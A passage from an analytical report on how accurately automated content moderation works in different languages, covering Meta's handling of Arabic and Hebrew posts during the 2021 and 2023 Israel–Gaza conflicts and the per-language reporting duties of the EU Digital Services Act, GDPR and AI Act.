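When Meta removed a post, it usually added a strike to the user's account, and strikes brought penalties. Meta treated praise of a listed organisation as more serious than hate speech or incitement to violence, and punished it with longer or additional restrictions. Palestinians were more likely to break the rule against such praise, and filters were also more likely to wrongly classify their posts as violations.

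Suppose a journalist in Gaza quotes a Hamas statement and the filter wrongly flags her report as praise. Meta removes the post and gives her a strike, and may then show her later posts to fewer people, even if they are harmless. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it placed their posts lower in other people's feeds. It cancelled a strike only after a successful appeal, so people who hadn't appealed still had their false strikes when BSR did its review.

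Some drops in readership that month had causes other than strikes. Two technical faults affected Instagram stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May, and Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine.

### The Al-Aqsa hashtag

Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers on 7 May. Many people posted about the mosque using the hashtag #AlAqsa, but Instagram hid the hashtag from search results.

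The block on #AlAqsa came from a hashtag blocklist rather than a classifier. An employee of one of Meta's outsourcing firms was updating the blocklist from a US Treasury list of terms, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group named after the mosque. The employee added #AlAqsa, which is also the mosque's name. Users also found two Arabic spellings of the hashtag blocked, according to QUT's *Social media platforms are complicit in censoring Palestinian voices*.

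A name detector makes the opposite mistake when it labels the town in Madurai Mani Iyer's name as a place, but that error affects only one document, while a blocklist entry applies to everyone at once. Any Arabic speaker would have known what the word usually meant, but the process didn't require anyone to check. Meta explained the error on 12 May, the day after users reported it. It later required its own expert teams to approve new entries, and in 2023 it said it knew of no comparable mistake since.

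### Over-enforcement and under-enforcement

BSR calls wrong removals and penalties over-enforcement, and failures to act on violating posts under-enforcement. It found both in each language:

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | More wrong removals per user | More violating posts left up |
| Also found | Incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas left up | Wrong removals and account restrictions |
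| Hostile speech classifier | Yes | No |
| Reviewers | Too few, and some may not have known the dialect | Too few, but fluent |

"Per user" means that BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine. The number of mistakes per user can differ between languages even when the false positive rate is the same. Suppose each language has 1,000 users and the filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts in both. If the Arabic speakers write 20 harmless posts each and the Hebrew speakers write ten, the filter will wrongly remove 200 posts in Arabic and 100 in Hebrew. BSR also had no data on whether people broke the rules more often in one of the languages. Its finding shows that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes, but only suggests that the system was less accurate in Arabic.

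The lack of a Hebrew classifier probably contributed to both main findings, because no classifier was flagging hostile Hebrew posts or mistakenly flagging harmless ones. Launching one should therefore have protected more people from Hebrew abuse but also caused some wrong removals in Hebrew.

Meta harmed Palestinians both by removing too many of their posts and by removing too few of the Hebrew posts that threatened them. A more lenient Arabic filter would have solved only the first problem. Jewish users also complained that Meta missed abuse. Organisations that monitor antisemitism found posts that stayed up despite clearly breaking Meta's rules, and BSR thought that Meta's teams lacked speakers of some of the languages used, including small European ones. Meta recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target, so it couldn't tell whether antisemitism had increased.

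### Effects and intent

BSR concluded that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. It found no sign that Meta or individual employees had deliberately favoured or harmed either side. It described the unequal results as unintentional bias, which arises when a policy looks neutral, or exists for legal reasons, but affects some people differently.

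Rights groups disagreed with BSR about intent. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they welcomed the review but blamed the company's "constant and deliberate actions" against Palestinian voices. BSR had access to staff and internal documents, which makes its view more credible than an outsider's guess. But BSR depended on what Meta chose to share, and people who discriminate on purpose rarely admit it in interviews.

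The remedy depends on intent, because a better classifier can correct an accidental disparity but won't help if managers want the unequal result. In some cases, such as the list of banned organisations, it is hard to tell whether the disparity was intended. BSR noted that known violent Israeli groups were missing from the list and that this might amount to discrimination, whatever the reason.

### What Meta promised

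BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten and parts of four more, promised to study six, and rejected one, on funding research into counterterrorism law. It added that the reply didn't mean it accepted BSR's findings. Here is what became of the recommendations most relevant to filtering:

| Recommendation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew classifier | Launched | Complete | – | – |
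| Study of a classifier for Arabic dialects | Experiments begun | Complete | – | – |
| Sending posts to reviewers by dialect | Under study | In progress | In progress | Complete |
| Counting hate speech by target group | Under study | In progress | In progress | Dropped |

Meta (2023) counts its work on Arabic dialects as "complete" after deciding to add software that recognises which dialect a post is in. This software helps to choose a reviewer, but it isn't a hostile speech classifier trained on Palestinian Arabic.

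Meta also made its penalties milder. From February 2023, Facebook blocked profiles from posting at the seventh strike instead of the second, so a single false strike mattered less. Meta narrowed its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations to "glorification" and stopped giving strikes for unclear references to the worst events and ideologies on its list (Meta, 2024). These changes limit the damage from a filter's mistakes without making it more accurate.

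### Lower thresholds in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta's managers made the automatic filters stricter by lowering their threshold from 80% to 40% across the region, and later to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* repeats the Journal's figures.

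A comment that scored 30% would then stay up if it came from Israel but not if it came from the West Bank. If the scores were accurate probabilities, between 60% and 75% of the comments scoring from 25% to 40% would be harmless. If the classifier was worse at Palestinian Arabic, that share could be higher.

Meta's spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. This approach equalises the harm that readers see but treats writers unequally. Suppose two regions produce 1,000 comments each, 100 of them harmful in the first and 200 in the second. A filter with recall of 0.80 leaves 20 harmful comments up in the first region and 40 in the second. To leave only 20 in the second, it needs recall of 0.90, and the lower threshold might raise the false positive rate there from 5% to 12%. The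 filter would then catch 96 of the second region's 800 harmless comments, compared with 45 of 900 in the first.

An engineer at Meta warned at the time that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users, according to BBC News' *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*. Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and defended it as a response to a "spike in hateful content". It said it had since reversed its wartime measures, but did not say when.

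Meta had separately told the Oversight Board that it was using lower thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. According to the Board, these covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. They were still in force on 11 December. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned a video that Instagram's filter had removed, which showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike at or near the hospital in Gaza. Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had rated the video as very likely to break the rules. It restored the video, with a warning screen, only after the Board took up the case. The Board also overturned the removal of a post about Israeli hostages, so the stricter approach affected content about both sides.

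Meanwhile, the Hebrew classifier that Meta had marked as complete in September wasn't checking Instagram comments. Meta admitted internally that it had too little data to use it there, according to the Middle East Institute. The company had warned in 2022 that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. When the war began, Instagram comments had a stricter filter for Palestinians and no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, an imbalance much like that of 2021.

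### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Meta launched its system for routing Arabic posts by dialect in November 2024, three and a half years after the events that prompted it. The system detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators who are likely to understand it. In its final update, Meta (2025) says it expects the system to reduce errors, but it gives no error rates from before or after the launch. Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it says it was already following before the review. It dropped the plan to count hate speech by target group because of limited resources.

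Better routing can't help with posts that no human reviews or that aren't in Arabic. Of the 1,050 wrongly suppressed posts and accounts in Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine, and most of the content was in English. These cases show that wrongful suppression wasn't limited to Palestinian Arabic, but the organisation had publicly asked people to send them in, so the proportions don't measure how often Meta made mistakes about each side.

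The BBC's figures are consistent with this. In the year after the October attack, reactions, comments and shares on the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news outlets fell by 77%. They rose by 37% for 20 Israeli outlets and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, so the Arabic language alone can't explain the fall. But the figures measure readers' activity, not moderation. Meta said pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and disrupted internet access in Gaza may also have contributed.

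The most recent evidence comes from 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's policies. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) analyses 3,520 complaints about Facebook and Instagram that users sent to the group. Meta reversed its decision in 926 of these cases (26%) after 7amleh intervened. Elsewhere, the report lists only 17 restored cases before 7 October 2023 and 330 after it, far fewer than 926 in total, so the apparent rise is doubtful. The complaints also aren't a random sample of Meta's decisions, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They do prove that Meta made hundreds of mistakes, but they are weak evidence for Cristiano's conclusion that the silencing was intentional.

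The report's example of "shaheed" is more closely tied to language. Palestinians often use the word, usually translated as "martyr", for civilians killed in the conflict, but Meta treated it as a sign of support for terrorism. Cristiano could identify the rule involved in 14 complaints about the word, and in 12 of them it was the rule on dangerous organisations. Such complaints became much rarer after Meta changed its approach in July 2024. The numbers are small, but the drop is some evidence that a company can fix some over-enforcement by changing a rule about one word, without retraining anything.

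Evidence on Hebrew is thinner. 7amleh reports that its classifier found more than 2.5 million harmful Hebrew posts in 2024. In *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*, Abukhater (2025) adds several thousand manually checked cases and attributes their number to the lack of an effective Hebrew classifier. Neither count gives the share of harmful posts that Meta missed, because that also depends on how many it caught. The 2.5 million figure also depends on the accuracy of 7amleh's classifier, which has to recognize the same slang and coded threats as Meta's.

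## European law on accuracy in each language

Meta published no error rates for Arabic or Hebrew after the conflict of May 2021. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires the largest online platforms, including Meta's, to report how accurate their automatic moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which include Maltese and Irish but not Arabic.

### What platforms must report

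Article 15 of the Act covers nearly all services that carry or host other people's content, apart from small firms. These services must publish a yearly report that describes any automatic moderation and gives indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 adds duties for very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report every six months, break the accuracy figures down by official language, and state the number and language skills of their moderators for each language.

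At first, each company chose its own indicators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates from July 2025, which companies use to report precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right). A moderator counts towards a language only if they have at least a B2 (roughly upper intermediate) level in it.

The templates also have a rule for posts that mix languages. If a German video with English subtitles breaks content rules, it counts as German when the violation is in the sound and as English when it is in the subtitles. If the violation is equally in both, the video counts in both languages, and if it is only in the pictures, the video counts in neither. This is sensible, but the platform has to know which part of a post broke the rules.

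The instructions are less clear about recall, which platforms are asked to report "for automatically removed content". But recall also depends on the posts that the filter missed, and a platform can find those only by checking content that stayed up. The platform must describe its method, but the templates don't prescribe a sample.

### The first reports on the common templates

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first such reports from eight social networks, which cover July to December 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (The paper says in one place that LinkedIn covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.)

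Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language, because Belgium's figure would combine Dutch, French and German, and a Hungarian post from Romania would count as Romanian.

These are the overall figures. The last column is my estimate of how common rule-breaking items were among those each platform used for its calculation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
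|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 75% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | None possible |

For TikTok, the estimate starts with 100 items that broke the rules. A recall of 0.938 means that the filter missed 6.2 of them, and a precision of 0.976 means that it wrongly removed about 2.3 other items, making 8.5 errors. An accuracy of 0.918 means that the filter misjudged 8.2% of all items, so there were about 104 items (8.5 / 0.082), of which 100 broke the rules.

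TikTok therefore seems to have measured its filter almost entirely on content that broke the rules, perhaps because it used items that the filter or a user had already flagged. Facebook's figures fit a sample much closer to everything people post. Harmful posts are far harder to find in such a sample, so TikTok's recall of 0.94 and Facebook's of 0.52 don't show that TikTok protects its users better. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same items, because its precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 0.89, which is more than it reported. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over several filters or countries, and if other platforms did the same, my estimates for them are rough.

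Facebook's accuracy is the least informative figure in the table. Suppose that 50 posts in 100,000 break the rules, and the filter removes 26 of them and one harmless post. Its recall is 0.52 and its precision 0.96, as in Facebook's report, and its accuracy is 0.99975. A filter that removed nothing would still have an accuracy of 0.9995. Similarly, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) claims that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted worldwide in a quarter, but even 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million mistakes.

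YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its filters missed 99.85% of the user content that broke its rules. It seems more likely that YouTube defined a miss in an unusual way. Either way, the figure can't be used to judge how well YouTube protects people in any language.

### Facebook's figures for 24 languages

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the last before the common templates, gives one indicator for every official language. It is the automation overturn rate, the share of automatic removals that Meta later reversed. The report covers January to June 2025 and counts reversals up to the end of July. Here are 11 of the 24 languages, with the number of reviewers that Facebook and Instagram share:

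| Language | Automatic removals reversed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 84 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

Maltese has the highest rate and Slovenian the lowest, so small languages don't always do worse on this measure. Italian and Spanish have more than three times Estonian's rate, despite having far more text to train on.

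But a low rate may only mean that few people complained. Suppose Meta's filters remove 1,000 posts in each of two languages and are wrong about 200 of them in each. If half of the people affected complain in the first language and a tenth in the second, and reviewers correct every mistake they see, the rates will be 10% and 2%. A reviewer who doesn't understand a post may also be less likely to restore it. Meta had no reviewers for Irish, although it also has about 4,600 people worldwide who judge content such as nudity that doesn't depend on language. Meta calls the rate only a "directionally approximate" indicator, since some mistakes stay uncorrected and some reversals don't correct a mistake.

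The report also doesn't give the number of removals in each language. The Maltese rate could come from 20 reversals among 81 removals, with a margin of error of nine percentage points, or from thousands of removals.

Spam made up 56% of Facebook's automatic removals in the EU and hateful conduct only 2%, so a filter could have a good overturn rate in Slovenian while handling Slovenian hate speech badly. Meta's headline overturn rate, for Facebook and Instagram combined, was 4.1%. This is lower than the rate for any single language on Facebook, so the headline rate alone makes Facebook's filters look much more reliable than they are in any language. It probably includes accounts and other items that have no language.

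Reversed removals also can't measure missed harm. The closest figure in the report is that users made 1.9 million complaints about posts Meta had decided to leave up, and Meta then removed about 190,000 posts, but it doesn't break the number down by language.

The common templates should help because they include recall. However, Meta may still be calculating precision from reversals, since an overturn rate of 4.1% corresponds to a precision of 0.959, and Facebook reported 0.96 for the next half-year. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge its decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reaching the reporting tool used to take 11 to 20 clicks and will take two. If complaints also become easier, more people will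 get their posts back, and a precision figure based on reversals will fall even if the filter hasn't changed.

Outsiders can't check any of these figures without access to the posts. Article 37 requires independent audits of the largest services, which Zornetta (2026) regards as one of the Act's most important answers to unverifiable disclosures. An auditor could ask native speakers to judge a sample of posts in each language, including ones the platform left up. Such audits may become more urgent as platforms rely less on human moderators. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to 5,900 between March and August 2026 as it moved work to AI.

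### Languages without a row

The templates have no rows for Arabic, Turkish, Ukrainian or Russian, because they aren't official EU languages. Maltese has about half a million speakers, while Arabic and Turkish each have millions in the EU. Meta says it has extra reviewers for such languages but doesn't say how many. Catalan, with more speakers than several official languages, has no row either.

Even full compliance would therefore not reveal a failure like the one in Palestinian Arabic. The figures by country wouldn't reveal such a failure either, since Turkish posts from Germany, for example, would be only a small part of the German total.

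Platforms could voluntarily publish figures for more languages, and the Act gives them another reason to measure accuracy in those languages. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess the risks they create for society, taking into account regional and linguistic aspects, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Neither article limits these duties to official languages.

### ChatGPT and other assistants

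On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

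The duty to report accuracy by language probably doesn't come with this designation. Article 42, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, places the language duties on "very large online platforms". The next paragraph, on user numbers, also names search engines, so their omission from the language duties looks deliberate. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) says the duty on moderators' languages covers both kinds of service, but the wording of Article 42 doesn't support this. OpenAI would still have to publish overall accuracy figures under Article 15.

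It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. They add that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks.

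The Act's definition of content moderation is also a problem, because it covers only illegal or forbidden content that users provide. A guard model that checks users' prompts seems to fit, but one that checks the assistant's own answers may not, and a refusal fits even less well. OpenAI could therefore report accurately on its moderation and still leave out much of what protects people who use ChatGPT in Maltese or Hungarian. The risk assessment is a better place to look for gaps in that protection, since it covers the design of the whole service.

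### Redaction tools and the GDPR

Privacy filters come under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to any information about a person who can be identified, but not to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, a company must judge whether someone can be identified by considering all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

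The American Safe Harbor rule has a fixed list of identifiers, but under the GDPR a record without a name can still be personal data. A neighbour could easily identify a patient recorded as the only Icelandic dentist in a small town. A name that the filter missed makes identification even easier.

Average recall is therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset is anonymous. If a tool finds 99% of Dutch names and 60% of Bengali ones, many of the Bengali speakers' records remain personal data, even if average recall is high. The company must still have a legal basis for using those records, keep them secure and respect people's rights over them. Publishing them as anonymous could expose those people and break the law.

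Article 25 also requires data protection by design. A company must take technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The article sets no minimum recall and doesn't mention language, but a company that knows its tool misses many Bengali names would find it hard to argue that doing nothing is appropriate. In the tests on hospital notes, fine-tuning on more varied names greatly narrowed the gap at low cost. The duty falls on the company that decides how to use the data. A developer who only publishes a filter for download is generally not responsible for how others use it.

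### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring equal performance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess asylum claims. Article 10 requires their training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and statistically suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level.

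The list of high-risk uses does not include a social network's hate speech filter or a tool for cleaning chat logs. The rules could apply to a name detector inside a recruitment system, for example if it hides applicants' names from the people who assess them. A detector trained mainly on English names would then be hard to defend in a city where many applicants have Turkish or Vietnamese names.

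The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

### Minimum accuracy in each language

A platform that truthfully reported a recall of 0.10 in Maltese would meet its reporting duty under Article 42. Sekwenz (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, points out that transparency alone has not ensured accountability, though the DSA combines it with other duties. The Commission could treat such a low figure as evidence that the platform had failed to reduce a serious risk, and it can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But it would have to argue each case without a legal minimum to cite.

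A fixed minimum accuracy for each language would help speakers of small languages most, because a platform loses little money by serving half a million Maltese speakers badly. Cost is a weaker excuse than it used to be, since Singapore's government built a competitive filter for local speech from about 26,000 texts.

However, a platform could meet a minimum for recall alone by lowering its threshold and removing many more harmless posts, so the law would also have to limit the false positive rate. A company might even switch off its Maltese filter, because a rule about automatic tools would then no longer apply to its moderation in Maltese. To prevent this, the minimum would have to apply to the combined result of all moderation, by software and people.

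Measuring that result is expensive. Estimating a recall of 0.90 to within six percentage points takes about 100 rule-breaking posts. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules, people would have to read around 200,000 randomly chosen posts to find them. Sampling more of the posts that the filter scores as suspicious would reduce the work, but could miss the kinds of abuse that the filter fails to detect. People also disagree about what is harmful, as PolyGuard's judges often did, so a platform just below the minimum could reasonably attribute its shortfall to the labels.

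These objections are strong against a high minimum, such as a recall of 0.90, but much weaker against a low one. WildGuard caught about 1% of harmful Tamil texts in the Singapore test. A failure that large would be obvious from 100 posts, even if people disagreed about a few of them. A low minimum would allow smaller gaps, but it would stop a company from claiming to moderate a language in which its filter hardly works.
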